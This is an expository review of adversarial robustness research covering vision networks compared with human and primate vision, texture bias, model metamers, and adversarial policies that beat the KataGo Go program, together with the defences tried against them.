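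Dapello, Marques and colleagues (2020), in *Simulating a Primary Visual Cortex at the Front of CNNs*, based their design on the primary visual cortex (V1), the first area of the cortex to process what the eyes see. They compared 30 networks with recordings from 102 V1 neurons in macaques. The networks that better predicted the neurons' responses were also more accurate under weak attacks, with a correlation of 0.85. The correlation alone doesn't show that resembling V1 makes a network robust. Training for robustness may itself produce the resemblance, since the adversarially trained networks predicted the neurons better than any other trained network.

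To test the idea, they replaced the first layers of standard networks with a fixed model of V1. The model has filters for edges of various angles and sizes, matched to measurements in primates, and then adds random noise like that of real neurons. At a perturbation budget of 1/255, the original ImageNet networks' accuracy fell almost to chance, while the new networks kept a substantial part of theirs. At large enough budgets, the new networks' accuracy also fell to 0%.

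Much of the robustness came from the noise, which is a warning sign because noise can hide gradients. Dapello and colleagues averaged the gradient over ten samples of the noise at each step of their attack. One reviewer, whose report NeurIPS (2020) published with the paper, thought ten might be too few and asked for attacks other than PGD. After more checks, the reviewer supported publication but was "still somewhat skeptical". Dapello and colleagues found that much of the robustness remained when they switched the noise off only during the attack, which suggests that training with noise had changed what the later layers learned.

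Later researchers have extended the approach. *Explicitly Modeling Pre-Cortical Vision with a Neuro-Inspired Front-End Improves CNN Robustness* (2024) adds the stages of vision before the cortex, and *Monkey upload* trains a network to match several areas of the macaque brain. Dapello and colleagues demonstrated their improvement against perturbations an eighth of the size usually allowed on CIFAR-10, so it is some evidence that the design of the first layers matters, but not that this design solves the problem.

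### Is there a shared fault?

Failures in so many kinds of learner weaken the case against neural networks in particular. The learners may still share a fault, and the obvious candidate is that they minimise average error. Like standard networks, logistic regression and decision trees learn to fit the training examples, and their training doesn't reward correct predictions on inputs close to those examples.

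But this can't explain all of the failures. A support vector machine is trained to keep its boundary away from the training examples, and it failed too. Nearest neighbours doesn't minimise anything in training, and it fails because a stored image of another digit can be closest in pixel values, which is a problem with the distance measure or with having too few examples. The transfer results also fit more than one cause, since attacks transfer readily from logistic regression to support vector machines and decision trees but much less to nearest neighbours and deep networks.

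The comparison is also limited because the older methods are competitive only on easy tasks such as digit recognition. On photographs, every accurate learner tested here is a neural network trained by gradient descent, so these experiments can't rule out that a very different learner would be less vulnerable.

Borji (2022), in *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?*, argues that researchers should look for a new kind of model. He thinks the focus on tiny input changes has kept the field working with models that may be unable to solve the problem. Capsule networks and transformers are new designs, but he says they share basic building blocks with older networks. He also says that convolution, which applies the same small filter across a picture, favours texture over shape. Even automated searches for better designs only recombine the same parts.

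Borji proposes a harder test, in which a model should also withstand visible changes, including rotation, blur and partly hidden objects. This would eliminate more candidates and push researchers towards different ones. He suggests borrowing more from the brain, especially the feedback connections that carry signals from later stages of vision back to earlier ones.

This is a reasonable research programme, but there is little evidence that current building blocks are the obstacle. Decision trees and logistic regression contain no convolutions and are still vulnerable, while the diffusion classifier of Chen and colleagues is built on a U-Net, a standard convolutional design. If its robustness to adversarially altered images survives independent attacks, familiar components with a different objective will have achieved much of what Borji asks for.

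## Comparison with human vision, and whether it is the right standard

People classify photographs accurately and usually don't notice the changes that make networks fail. The case against the paradigm relies on human vision as evidence that these failures are avoidable. It also assumes that a network that sees differently from people sees wrongly. Experiments can test whether people are robust to such changes, but whether human vision is the right standard is partly a philosophical question.

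### Are people robust?

Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, showed 38 people photographs for 63 or 71 milliseconds each, followed by flashes of high-contrast noise that cut short further processing. The viewers had to choose between two classes, such as cat and dog. The researchers designed each change to the photographs to fool ten networks at once, because a change that fools many networks is more likely to fool a new one. They also blurred the networks' input towards the edges of the picture, as the eye does. They changed each colour value by up to 32 on the 0–255 scale, four times the usual limit for CIFAR-10.

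Changes that large might confuse people just by making the picture harder to see. As a control, the researchers turned each change upside down before adding it. The flipped changes were equally strong but almost never fooled a network, and viewers made more mistakes with the upright ones. In another test, viewers had to choose between two wrong answers, such as "cat" or "dog" for an aeroplane altered towards "dog". They picked the attacker's target more often than chance.

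Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) report what appear to be the same data in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, and put the rise in errors at 4 to 9 percentage points. Two networks not used to build the attacks were much easier to fool than people, with attack success rates of 57–89%. Elsayed and colleagues say that people with unlimited time generally still gave the original label, and suggest that feedback connections in the brain may make unhurried viewers more robust. Unhurried viewers may also be vulnerable, but not to attacks built on networks without feedback.

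Veerabadran and colleagues then removed the time limit and used smaller changes, from 2 to 16 on the 0–255 scale. In one experiment, 389 people saw two altered copies of the same picture side by side. One copy might be altered towards "cat" and the other towards "truck", although the picture showed neither. When asked which copy looked more like a cat, or which looked more like a truck, people tended to pick the one altered towards that class. Their answers depended on the question, so they can't simply have been choosing the more distorted copy.

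The effect was reliable but small. At a budget of 2, people gave the predicted answer 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A network that the researchers hadn't used to build the attack gave the predicted answer 85.3% of the time. When people were asked what a single altered picture showed, they made few mistakes even at a budget of 16. So the changes bias human judgement slightly but don't make people misclassify pictures the way networks do.

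Attacks built on robust networks affect people much more than attacks built on standard ones. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, showed 119 people altered photographs for 200 milliseconds each and asked them to choose among nine animal categories. The $L_2$ budget was 30, equivalent to moving every colour value by about 20 on the 0–255 scale. Changes built on a standard ResNet-50 hardly affected people's answers, but with changes built on an adversarially trained ResNet-50, about 90% of answers no longer matched the original category. When the researchers targeted a particular category, people chose it 60% of the time, against 11% by chance. Blending in a real photograph of the target category within the same budget had no such effect. Varying the viewing time between 100 and 800 milliseconds made little difference.

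It is not clear that these pictures *fool* people. We usually judge that a change to a photograph preserves its correct label because people still give that label. If nine people in ten no longer see a dog, perhaps the picture no longer shows one. Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust*, cite a demonstration by Florian Tramèr and others that an attacker with an $L_2$ budget above 20 can change what people see just by pasting in a small object. Gaziv and colleagues used a budget above 20, as did Elsayed and colleagues, whose budget comes to about 49.

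Gaziv and colleagues' result is better evidence about robust networks than about human weakness. The network was trained against changes of length 3, yet the directions it found were still meaningful to people at ten times that length. Disrupting people took changes about twice as large as those needed to disrupt a separately trained robust network to the same degree, and the gap between people and standard networks was far wider.

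### An attack that nobody can run on a person

All of these experiments use transfer attacks, because nobody can compute the gradient of a person's answer with respect to a picture. Transfer attacks can greatly understate vulnerability. Papernot and colleagues' deep network resisted most of the digits altered to fool other models but hardly any of those altered to fool it directly. The human experiments therefore show only that people are at least this susceptible, and an attack tailored to them might fool them much more often.

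Guo and colleagues came closer to a tailored attack by recording from a monkey's inferior temporal cortex, the last stage of the brain pathway that recognises objects. They repeated the following steps over six days:

1. Fit a robust network to predict how each of 21 recording sites responds to pictures.
2. Run PGD on the fitted network to find small changes that should alter a site's response the most.
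3. Show the monkey the original and altered pictures for 100 milliseconds each, and record the real responses.
4. Refit the network to the new recordings.

At the smallest budget, an $L_2$ length of 1, the effect on the neurons grew 2.7-fold between the second day and the sixth. This suggests that an attack based on a poor model of the brain can miss a lot. People trying to tell such pictures from the originals were right 51% of the time, about the same as guessing.

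Relative to their normal range of responses, the monkey's neural sites were about a tenth as sensitive as units in a standard ResNet-50, but slightly more sensitive than units in two adversarially trained networks. An image change of length 2.5, under 2 per colour value on the 0–255 scale, could make a site respond as strongly to a type of picture that normally produced little response as to the type that normally produced the strongest. Since better attacks could only raise the estimates of the monkey's sensitivity, Guo and colleagues conclude that units in adversarially trained networks are already at least as robust as these neurons.

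They find it paradoxical that primates seem to see robustly even though their neurons are this sensitive. Either primate vision is less robust than it seems, or the brain corrects the errors when it combines many neurons or at a later stage. The comparison covers only single units in one animal, so it gives little evidence of how often a monkey would misclassify a picture. But it weakens the hope that copying the brain's representations would be enough to make a network robust.

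*MAME* instead uses people's responses to guide a search for different pictures that they perceive as the same. This kind of search needs no gradient, but a person has to respond at every step, whereas a PGD attack can query a network thousands of times.

Until someone finds a stronger attack on people, the fairest comparison gives the attacker equally little access to people and networks. Standard networks did much worse than people in such comparisons, even at perturbation budgets as low as 2, so it is hard to blame their failure on a limit that applies to every learner. The comparison still favours people somewhat, because attacks should transfer more easily from one network to another than from a network to a brain. Nobody knows how robust people are at larger budgets.

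Even if people are much more robust than networks, this doesn't show which part of a network's design or training is wrong, because people differ from networks in nearly every aspect of both. Veerabadran and colleagues point to people's richer experience, their use of vision for many goals besides labelling, their grasp of three-dimensional objects, and the feedback connections in the brain. These are differences in data, objective and architecture. Gaziv and colleagues say they don't claim that human robustness comes from adversarial training.

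### Texture and shape

A network could match people's labels on ordinary photographs while using different cues. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos and Michaelis, 2018) tested this with pictures that combine the shape of one object and the texture of another. When a standard ResNet-50 was shown a picture of a cat with elephant skin, its top answer was "Indian elephant", with a probability of 63.9%. According to *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025), people choose the shape about 95% of the time on this test, while standard networks such as ResNet-50 choose the texture on 70–80% of trials.

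Wei Dai cited this kind of evidence when he argued that adversarial training only treats symptoms. But Geirhos and Michaelis also trained the same ResNet-50 on a version of ImageNet in which they replaced the pictures' textures with unrelated ones, and it learned to use shape. The same architecture and optimiser can therefore learn either cue, and the preference for texture depends heavily on the data.

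Texture bias is different from adversarial vulnerability. Elephant skin is plainly visible, and changing each pixel by at most 8/255 can't erase it, so a classifier could rely on texture and still be robust to small changes. Both are departures from human vision, but correcting one won't necessarily correct the other.

Preference for shape has risen in some very large models. *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters* (Djolonga, Mustafa and colleagues, 2023) reported the closest match to people's preference for shape at the time. One of Davis's readers cited its model. *VFA* (2024) found that larger models also rely on a narrower range of fine and coarse detail, as people do. It estimates that a model with about 31 billion parameters would match the human range if this trend continues.

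Later work suggests that model size is not the main factor in preference for shape. *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (2024) compared models that answer questions about pictures and found no clear link between the size of the language model and preference for shape. GPT-4V, an OpenAI model, had one of the lowest scores. *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025) trained an ordinary ResNet-50 on pictures degraded to imitate how human sight develops from infancy. The network's preference for shape came close to the human level and exceeded that of every other model tested, including much larger multimodal ones.

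Researchers have also begun to doubt the test itself. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* reports that removing background texture from the test pictures raised standard networks' shape scores about as much as retraining on altered textures did. The score can therefore rise without any change in how a network processes shape. People also don't agree well about the textures. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) measured agreement of 0.29 for the textures in the original test and 0.73 for the shapes. For its replacement pictures, agreement was 0.80 for textures and 0.98 for shapes.

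Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, suppressed shape, texture or colour in turn, instead of using images with conflicting cues, and measured how well people and networks performed. Convolutional networks relied mainly on local shape, meaning small pieces of contour, and newer designs and training methods reduced this reliance considerably. Reliance also varied by field. Models for everyday photographs relied most on shape, medical models on colour, and models for satellite and aerial images more on texture. This suggests that networks learn to use whatever predicts the labels in their training data, rather than having a fixed bias towards one cue.

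### Pictures that only a network treats as the same

Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, looked for inputs that look different to people but produce nearly the same response in a network, the reverse of adversarial examples. A model metamer is an input that produces nearly the same activity in some layer of a network as a natural picture, even if the two look completely different. To make one, they started from random noise and adjusted it by gradient descent until the layer's activity matched. If the network discards only information that people also discard, people should be able to recognise the result.

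People mostly couldn't recognise the pictures. When they sorted them into 16 categories, their accuracy fell to near chance for pictures generated from the last layers of ten standard vision networks, although the networks still gave the original labels. Many of the pictures looked like noise. Networks that had learned without labels did no better, nor did networks trained to rely less on texture. Networks that recognise spoken words had the same problem.

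Adversarial training made metamers more recognisable, but never fully recognisable. The amount of robustness mattered less than one might expect. Robustness and recognisability had a correlation of 0.73 across 26 vision models, but most of this came from the difference between models with and without adversarial training. In a separate comparison of 25 adversarially trained models, the correlation was only 0.31 and not statistically significant. Feather and colleagues also compared a network with a simulated visual cortex at its front to one modified to avoid distortion when it shrinks an image. The two were about equally robust, but the second had much more recognisable metamers.

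Other networks also usually failed to recognise a standard network's metamers. *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) found that metamers can become recognisable if they have to match several networks at once. Much of what a network ignores therefore seems to be specific to that network. This differs from the pattern in adversarial examples that transfer, and it looks more like a failure of the data and objective to determine what the network should ignore than a shared preference for the wrong function.

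The choice of search method affects what researchers find. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) used a gradient-free search to look for very different pictures that produce the same response in a network. For the late layers of standard networks, other networks recognised these pictures far more often than they recognised metamers. So a standard network treats some recognisable pictures as equivalent, as well as some unrecognisable ones. Searches that start from noise tend to find pictures that still look like noise, as with Salvatore and colleagues' samples.

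Each person might have metamers that nobody else would recognise, but researchers can't generate them without access to the brain. Feather and colleagues argue that a recognition system need not have such peculiarities, since changes to training and architecture made them less severe in networks.

### How close are the most robust networks to people?

Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, tested four of the best adversarially trained ImageNet networks on pictures well outside any small perturbation budget. They used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures on which two of the networks disagreed. One network might label a picture a lion, for example, and the other a race car. Sixty people then chose between the two labels, ten per picture.

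Each of the four networks agreed with people 48.6–51.3% of the time on the pictures designed to target it, while the majority answer among the other viewers matched a person's answer about 86% of the time. On each picture, the two networks always give opposite answers, so exactly one matches each viewer and the average must be 50%. The informative result is that no network was clearly more human-like than the others, even on pictures where all ten people agreed.

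Seventeen other robust networks, which had no part in making the pictures, give a fairer comparison. On average they agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. Networks with higher accuracy under attack did not agree with people more often. The pictures still favour people somewhat, because the researchers chose ones that robust networks disagreed about. Nobody has selected pictures in the same way for disagreement between two people.

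Reznik and colleagues attribute the mismatch to adversarial training controlling a network's answers only near natural pictures. This fits the prediction that such training protects against little beyond the changes it covers. But Gaziv and colleagues found that a robust network could steer human judgement with changes ten times as large as its training allowed for. Even far from the training pictures, robust networks evidently share some category boundaries with people, though they get others wrong. *Foveation* (2026) describes a more specific resemblance. Harrington and Deza found that people recognise pictures made with robust networks in much the same way as pictures that imitate the crowded, texture-like view at the edge of human vision.

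An older dispute concerns whether people can understand pictures that fool standard networks. In *Humans can decipher adversarial images* (2019), Zhou and Firestone reported that people could often guess which label a machine would give, even for pictures resembling television static. In *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* (2020), Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers replied that people were making educated guesses from superficial features such as colour. When Dujmović and colleagues controlled the choice of pictures and the available answers, agreement between people and machines fell to near chance. Even people who can guess a machine's label may not see what the machine detects.

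### Real features, artefacts and errors

Ilyas and colleagues called adversarial examples a "fundamentally human" phenomenon, which implies that a network using non-robust features has made no mistake about the data. The philosopher Cameron Buckner takes this argument further in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), which compares non-robust features with a puzzle from Nelson Goodman. Something is "grue" if it is green before some future date and blue after it. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so the evidence supports both "emeralds are green" and "emeralds are grue". Goodman concluded that we prefer "green" only because it is entrenched in our practices. W. V. Quine replied that evolution shaped our sense of similarity, so that sense is at least some guide to which patterns will continue.

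This is the problem of inductive bias in another form. But a prediction based on "grue" will fail once the date passes, whereas non-robust features still work on new photographs and fail when an attacker reverses them. Buckner points out that Quine's defence gives us a reason to trust the patterns we notice, but no reason to think that patterns we can't see are worthless.

A pattern that people can't see could be noise that a network has memorised by mistake. Buckner argues that Ilyas and colleagues' results rule this out for a significant share of non-robust features, but that doesn't make those features real properties of the objects. They could be artefacts, which are useful for prediction but come partly from the way a system processes its input. For example, you can use a lens flare in a photograph to work out where the light is, but there is no flare in the scene. But a pattern can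 be real even if most people can't see it, like the colour contrasts that some birds see in plumage. Whether something counts as an artefact also depends on the purpose, since a film director may add lens flares deliberately.

Buckner proposes three ways to tell these cases apart:

- Classify the different kinds of useful non-robust feature and find out which design choices produce each one.
- Look for the same feature with many different methods, since an artefact of one method is unlikely to appear in all of them.
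- Test whether acting on the feature lets scientists control the thing they are studying.

Results published since then are mixed on the second test. In Li and colleagues' experiments, features that help networks trained on labels were much less useful under other training objectives, which suggests they are artefacts. But Veerabadran and colleagues found that tiny changes to pictures push people's judgements in the same direction as networks'. Human vision learned in a very different way, so this is some evidence that part of what networks detect is in the pictures. Some of it probably isn't, because those changes had to fool several networks at once, and changes built on a single standard network hardly affected people in Gaziv and colleagues' study.

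The third test works less well for photographs. Editing a picture doesn't change the animal that was photographed, whether the edit alters a faint texture or the shape of an ear. The test is more useful in fields like protein science, where researchers can alter a molecule and see whether it folds as the network predicts.

### The standard depends on the aim

The designers of ordinary image classifiers have already chosen human judgment as the standard. People supplied or checked the labels in datasets such as ImageNet, and the classifier is meant to give roughly the label that a person would. A classifier that changes its answer when people don't has departed from that function, whether the feature responsible is real or an artefact. By the definition used here, its training was misspecified. The "fundamentally human" argument doesn't remove this fault, but it helps to locate it. The designers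 wanted the classifier to judge similarity as people do, and neither the labels nor the average-error objective fully specified this.

Non-robust features help a classifier match human labels on unaltered photographs. Whether designers should accept these features depends on how much they care about altered inputs, which is a choice about the objective rather than a fact about learning.

A comparison with people can't by itself support the stronger claim that gradient descent has a bad inductive bias in general. People benefit from evolution and years of seeing objects move, so their robustness doesn't show what a better learner could get from labelled photographs alone. Human perception is also a poor standard when the aim is to go beyond it. Buckner speculates that AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting how proteins fold, may succeed partly because it uses patterns that people can't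 grasp. If so, training it to ignore those patterns could make its predictions worse.

Such systems can still be wrong, but we have to establish the error using something other than human perception, such as the measured structure of a protein or the distance that defines the right answer in the sphere problem. Elsayed and colleagues give the example of deciding whether a number is prime, where we want the correct answer rather than the one a hurried person would give. Failures on tasks like these are clearer evidence about a learner because differences between human and machine perception can't explain them.

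## Attacks on superhuman Go programs

Go is one of these tasks, because its rules determine the winner regardless of how the board looks to a person. Two players take turns placing black and white stones on the points of a 19-by-19 grid. Stones of the same colour that touch along the lines form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. A player who fills a group's last liberty captures the group and takes it off the board. A group is dead if its owner can't prevent its capture. The game ends when both players pass, and whoever controls more of the board wins.

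An attacker in Go can only place stones or pass, like any other player, whereas an attacker on an image classifier can alter pixels. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) attacked KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. They trained adversarial policies, which are players that learn to beat one particular opponent rather than to play well in general.

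### How KataGo chooses a move

KataGo, created by David Wu, combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations. For any position, the network gives a probability for each next move, called the policy, and an estimate of who will win, called the value. The search grows a tree of positions one at a time. At a position $x$ where it is KataGo's turn, the search follows the move $c$ with the highest

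$$\bar V(c) + \alpha\,\pi(c)\,\frac{\sqrt{S(x)-1}}{1+S(c)}$$

Here $\bar V(c)$ is the average value of the positions already explored after $c$, $\pi(c)$ is the policy's probability for $c$, $S$ counts the positions explored from a given point onwards, and $\alpha$ is a constant. The first term favours moves that have turned out well so far, and the second favours moves with a high policy probability that the search has rarely explored. On the opponent's turns, the search assumes the reply that is worst for KataGo. Each addition to the tree is called a visit, and after a set number of visits KataGo usually plays the move it has explored most.

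The network learns from games that KataGo plays against itself, a method called self-play. Gradient descent moves the policy towards the moves that the search chose and its value estimates towards the results of the games. Because the search plays better than the policy alone, it keeps giving the network better moves to imitate. The version that Wang and colleagues attacked had learned from about 57 million games.

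They estimate that this version plays like a weak professional without search and is superhuman above 128 visits per move. At 512 visits, its rating would be more than 600 points above the world's top player's, a gap at which the stronger side should win about 97% of games.

### Training a player to beat one opponent

Wang and colleagues' adversary had a much smaller network than KataGo's and started from random weights. It played against fixed copies of KataGo and learned only from its own moves, so that it would not just imitate its opponent. The researchers also changed its search so that, on KataGo's turns, it ran KataGo's network to choose a likely reply instead of assuming the best one. The attacker therefore needs to be able to run KataGo but does not need access to its weights. Since a random player would almost never beat a strong KataGo, the researchers started with early, weak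 versions and moved to stronger ones as the adversary began to win.

The first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search, after training with 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo. It took a small corner and scattered stones through the rest of the board, where KataGo was far ahead. KataGo then passed, although the rules it was trained on gave no points for territory that still contained enemy stones. Its network predicted a win by about 135 points on average, when one more pass would end the game with KataGo losing by 86.

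Neural networks can evaluate these positions correctly. The adversary's own network, trained by nearly the same method as KataGo's, predicted the final scores with a typical error of less than two points, compared with about 220 points for KataGo. The researchers suggest that KataGo failed because such games are very different from its self-play games.

A few lines of ordinary code stopped KataGo from passing while it still had useful moves, and the adversary then lost every game. But the patch created a new weakness. In some positions, whoever moves first loses stones, so a player should pass. Another adversary learned to set up such positions against the patched program.

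Wang and colleagues then repeated the attack on the patched KataGo and trained a second, much stronger adversary. It won all 1,048 games against KataGo playing without search. When KataGo used 4,096 visits per move, far more than it needs to play at a superhuman level, the adversary won 95.7% of games against the patched version and 97.3% against the original. Training the adversary took about a million games and 14% as much computation as training KataGo. An earlier version trained with 7.6% as much computation won 94% of games at 4,096 visits.

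More search helped KataGo, but the adversary still won 82% of 50 games when KataGo used a million visits per move and 72% of 50 when it used ten million, which takes over an hour per move on a high-end home computer. A Go expert on the team chose ten positions in which KataGo, using 1,600 visits, had missed its last chance to win. With 500,000 visits, it found a winning move in eight of them. But the adversary trained against stronger search had learned to set traps that took longer to close. In five positions from games that KataGo had lost at a million visits, it chose a losing move even with a billion visits.

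This adversary is a bad Go player. It lost to a novice on the research team and ranked at about a novice's level after more than 2,300 games on a public server. So KataGo beats professionals, the adversary beats KataGo and novices beat the adversary. In theory, idealised forms of self-play lead to a strategy that no opponent can exploit, but KataGo's training evidently has not produced one.

The attack also transfers to other superhuman programs. Without further training, the adversary won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. These rates are low, but the best human players almost never beat either program.

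People did much better once they understood the idea. Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, studied the adversary's games and then won 14 of 15 against the strongest program on the server, a version of KataGo that other people ran. He won even after giving it nine extra stones at the start, a handicap with which a human professional would beat practically anyone. He also beat KataGo and Leela Zero at 100,000 visits per move without a computer's help. Other players have since repeated the attack on several programs.

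### Groups that form a ring

The second adversary's strategy depends on groups that connect to themselves in a loop. The adversary first builds a small group that looks dead. KataGo surrounds this group, and the surrounding stones join into a ring. Over the next hundred moves or so, the adversary encloses the ring from outside, then fills its last liberty and captures it. Wang and colleagues call the attack cyclic, after the shape of the captured group.

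For most of the game, KataGo's network predicts a win with over 99% confidence, and the estimate often collapses only one move before the capture. A person could easily avoid the loss, for example by capturing the small group inside the ring in time.

The researchers confirmed that the ring itself causes the misjudgement. They changed one or two stones to break the ring in each position, without changing any group's liberties, which groups were dead, or the best next moves. Many versions of KataGo evaluated the original and altered positions very differently. The difference showed up most clearly in a few channels of the network's 26th layer. Later training on ring positions changed the same channels, although the original error may arise in an earlier layer.

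Wu proposes that the network computes how safe a group is by passing information from stone to stone. This works in an ordinary group, but in a ring the information returns to where it started, and the network can't detect the repetition. It therefore counts the same liberties several times and rates the group as very safe. The experiments with broken rings fit this account but don't test the double counting directly. KataGo's network also receives liberty counts as input, which could have corrected the error.

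If Wu is right, the network learned a rule that works for almost every group in normal play but fails on a rare shape. A search guided by this network doesn't correct the error until it reaches the capture, because the network also rates the earlier positions as safe.

### Three attempts at a defence

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, each time training new adversaries against the finished program. They wanted a program that avoids game-losing blunders that a person would not make, takes a lot of computation to attack, and can correct its mistakes when it has more time to search.

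The first defence was a change to KataGo's own training. Since December 2022, a small share of its self-play games, 0.08% at first and later a few tenths of a percent, has started from positions with rings. Wu put together many of these positions by hand. By May 2023 the original adversary won almost no games against KataGo with search. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the new version, and it won 47% of games at 4,096 visits, still relying on rings.

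Tseng and colleagues attacked two later versions of KataGo. Against the one from December 2023, they trained a cyclic adversary and a second adversary that used a different trick, which they called the gift attack. It leads KataGo to give away two stones as if it could capture one back, but the recapture would repeat an earlier board position, which the rules forbid. KataGo had trained with this rule, and its network received the forbidden moves as an input. *Adversarial policies in Go*, the researchers' collection of game records, includes a win by Pelrine against this version playing without search, but describes the technique as hard for people to learn.

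KataGo's developers then added positions from both attacks to its training. By May 2024, the cyclic adversary's win rate at 4,096 visits had fallen from 65% to 3%, and the gift adversary won none of its 200 games at 512 visits. But another cyclic adversary that built larger rings won 75% of games against the May 2024 version at 4,096 visits.

For the second defence, Tseng and colleagues alternated attack and defence for nine rounds. In each round they trained KataGo on 82% self-play games and 18% games against the latest adversary, then trained the adversary against the updated KataGo. At moderate search settings, each new defender usually beat all the earlier adversaries. The last adversary still won 42% of games against the last defender at 65,536 visits. The defence also weakened KataGo's ordinary play, as the undefended version beat the final defender in 66% of games when both used 4,096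 visits.

The third defence replaced the convolutional network used in KataGo and similar programs with a vision transformer. A convolutional network's small filters might encourage the stone-by-stone shortcut that Wu described, whereas a transformer can relate distant parts of the board directly. Tseng and colleagues trained one from scratch by self-play and estimated that it reached the level of the best human players at 32,768 visits. It won two of three games against professionals. The original adversary, which had never trained against a transformer, won 2.5% of games against it at 512 visits. After further training, the adversary won 78% at 65,536 visits.

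The table gives the main results. Every adversary used 600 visits per move. The last column compares the computing power used to train each adversary with that used to train its target. The adversary's total includes the training of any earlier adversary it started from.

| Target | Attack | Target's visits per move | Adversary's win rate | Adversary's training compute, relative to target's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
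| KataGo, 2022, no defence | Cyclic | 4,096 | 97% | 10% |
| KataGo, 2022, no defence | Cyclic | 10 million | 72% | 10% |
| KataGo, May 2023 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 47% | 13% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Cyclic | 65,536 | 27% | 13% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Cyclic | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
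| After nine rounds | Cyclic, final round | 4,096 | 59% | 26% |
| After nine rounds | Cyclic, final round | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| After nine rounds | Cyclic, separately trained | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| Vision transformer | Cyclic | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

The 10% in the first two rows is lower than Wang and colleagues' 14% because Tseng and colleagues used a higher estimate of the computing power needed to train KataGo. Most of the 467% for the transformer is computing power used to train the original adversary. Adapting that adversary took less computing power than training the transformer.

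The transformer result is evidence that convolution does not cause the failure. Tseng and colleagues conclude that the cause is either this style of self-play training or deep learning more generally, but say a much deeper transformer or some other design might avoid the failure. Mixed designs may help somewhat. In tests of *ResTNet* (2024), which alternates convolutional and transformer blocks, the cyclic adversary beat ordinary networks 70.44% of the time on average and did significantly worse against the mixed network. But according to Tseng and colleagues, the mixed network still misjudged some ring positions.

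### KataGo in 2026

KataGo itself has since moved to transformers. Its release notes from May 2026 list experimental support for training them, and in August the analysis service AI Sensei switched its servers to KataGo's strongest transformer network. AI Sensei's *Transformers are here* reports that the network plays much more strongly at the same number of visits and misreads complicated fights less often.

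Nobody seems to have published a test of these networks against a newly trained cyclic adversary, so the most recent version with a measured weakness is the one from May 2024. Tseng and colleagues' transformer also lost to cyclic attacks, so the new architecture alone is not a reason to expect immunity. But that transformer was a far weaker program and had not trained on ring positions.

KataGo also lost a match to a person in July 2026. Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat it 2–1 with a two-stone handicap, as Guancha's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026) reports. According to Yangcheng Evening News' *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), the handicap was worth about 17 points. Shin had five hours per game, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move and could not compute during his turns. After losing the first game heavily, he protected his lead by avoiding fights. He won through good play from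 a favourable start, not an adversarial attack, so the match provides little evidence about rings.

### Does the fault lie in self-play or in the learner?

Several explanations offered for the errors of image classifiers don't apply to Go. KataGo's blunders don't reflect a real pattern that people can't see, because it loses under the rules it was trained on. Its average skill is far above any person's, so general weakness can't explain the blunders either. Its training already includes an opponent who is trying to win, and it can check its judgement by search at every move. The game's complexity, which makes some mistakes unavoidable for any player, doesn't explain mistakes that a novice would avoid.

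However, self-play may train a program on too narrow a range of positions. When KataGo plays against itself, both sides misjudge rings in the same way, so neither learns to set traps with them. Rings rarely arise, and the error does little harm to the network's results. For this reason, Tseng and colleagues consider self-play a likely cause of the weakness. The training then resembles the average-error objective of an image classifier, since it rewards good judgement mainly on the positions that self-play reaches. This is misspecification by the definition used here, because a program can succeed at self-play without learning to beat a weak but unusual opponent. But the fault would be in how the program gets its training games, which engineers can change without giving up neural networks or gradient descent.

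KataGo's losses after it trained on rings are harder to explain this way. Once people understand that a ring can run out of liberties, they can defend rings of any size and shape. KataGo learned to handle the rings it had seen but still lost to new variants, which Tseng and colleagues judge no more difficult for a person. This result is some of the best evidence for the inductive-bias explanation, which predicts that training protects against little beyond the cases it covers.

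This evidence is still not decisive, because neither experiment shows what a network would learn from a large and varied collection of rings. Ring positions made up well under 1% of KataGo's games. The nine-round defence used many more games against an attacker, but in each round they came from a single adversary that tended to build one particular shape. Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any fixed attack takes little computing power, and they think a large enough collection of attacks might make a Go program fully robust. The obstacle is producing the attacks, which took 18 times as much computing power as the defence in their nine rounds.

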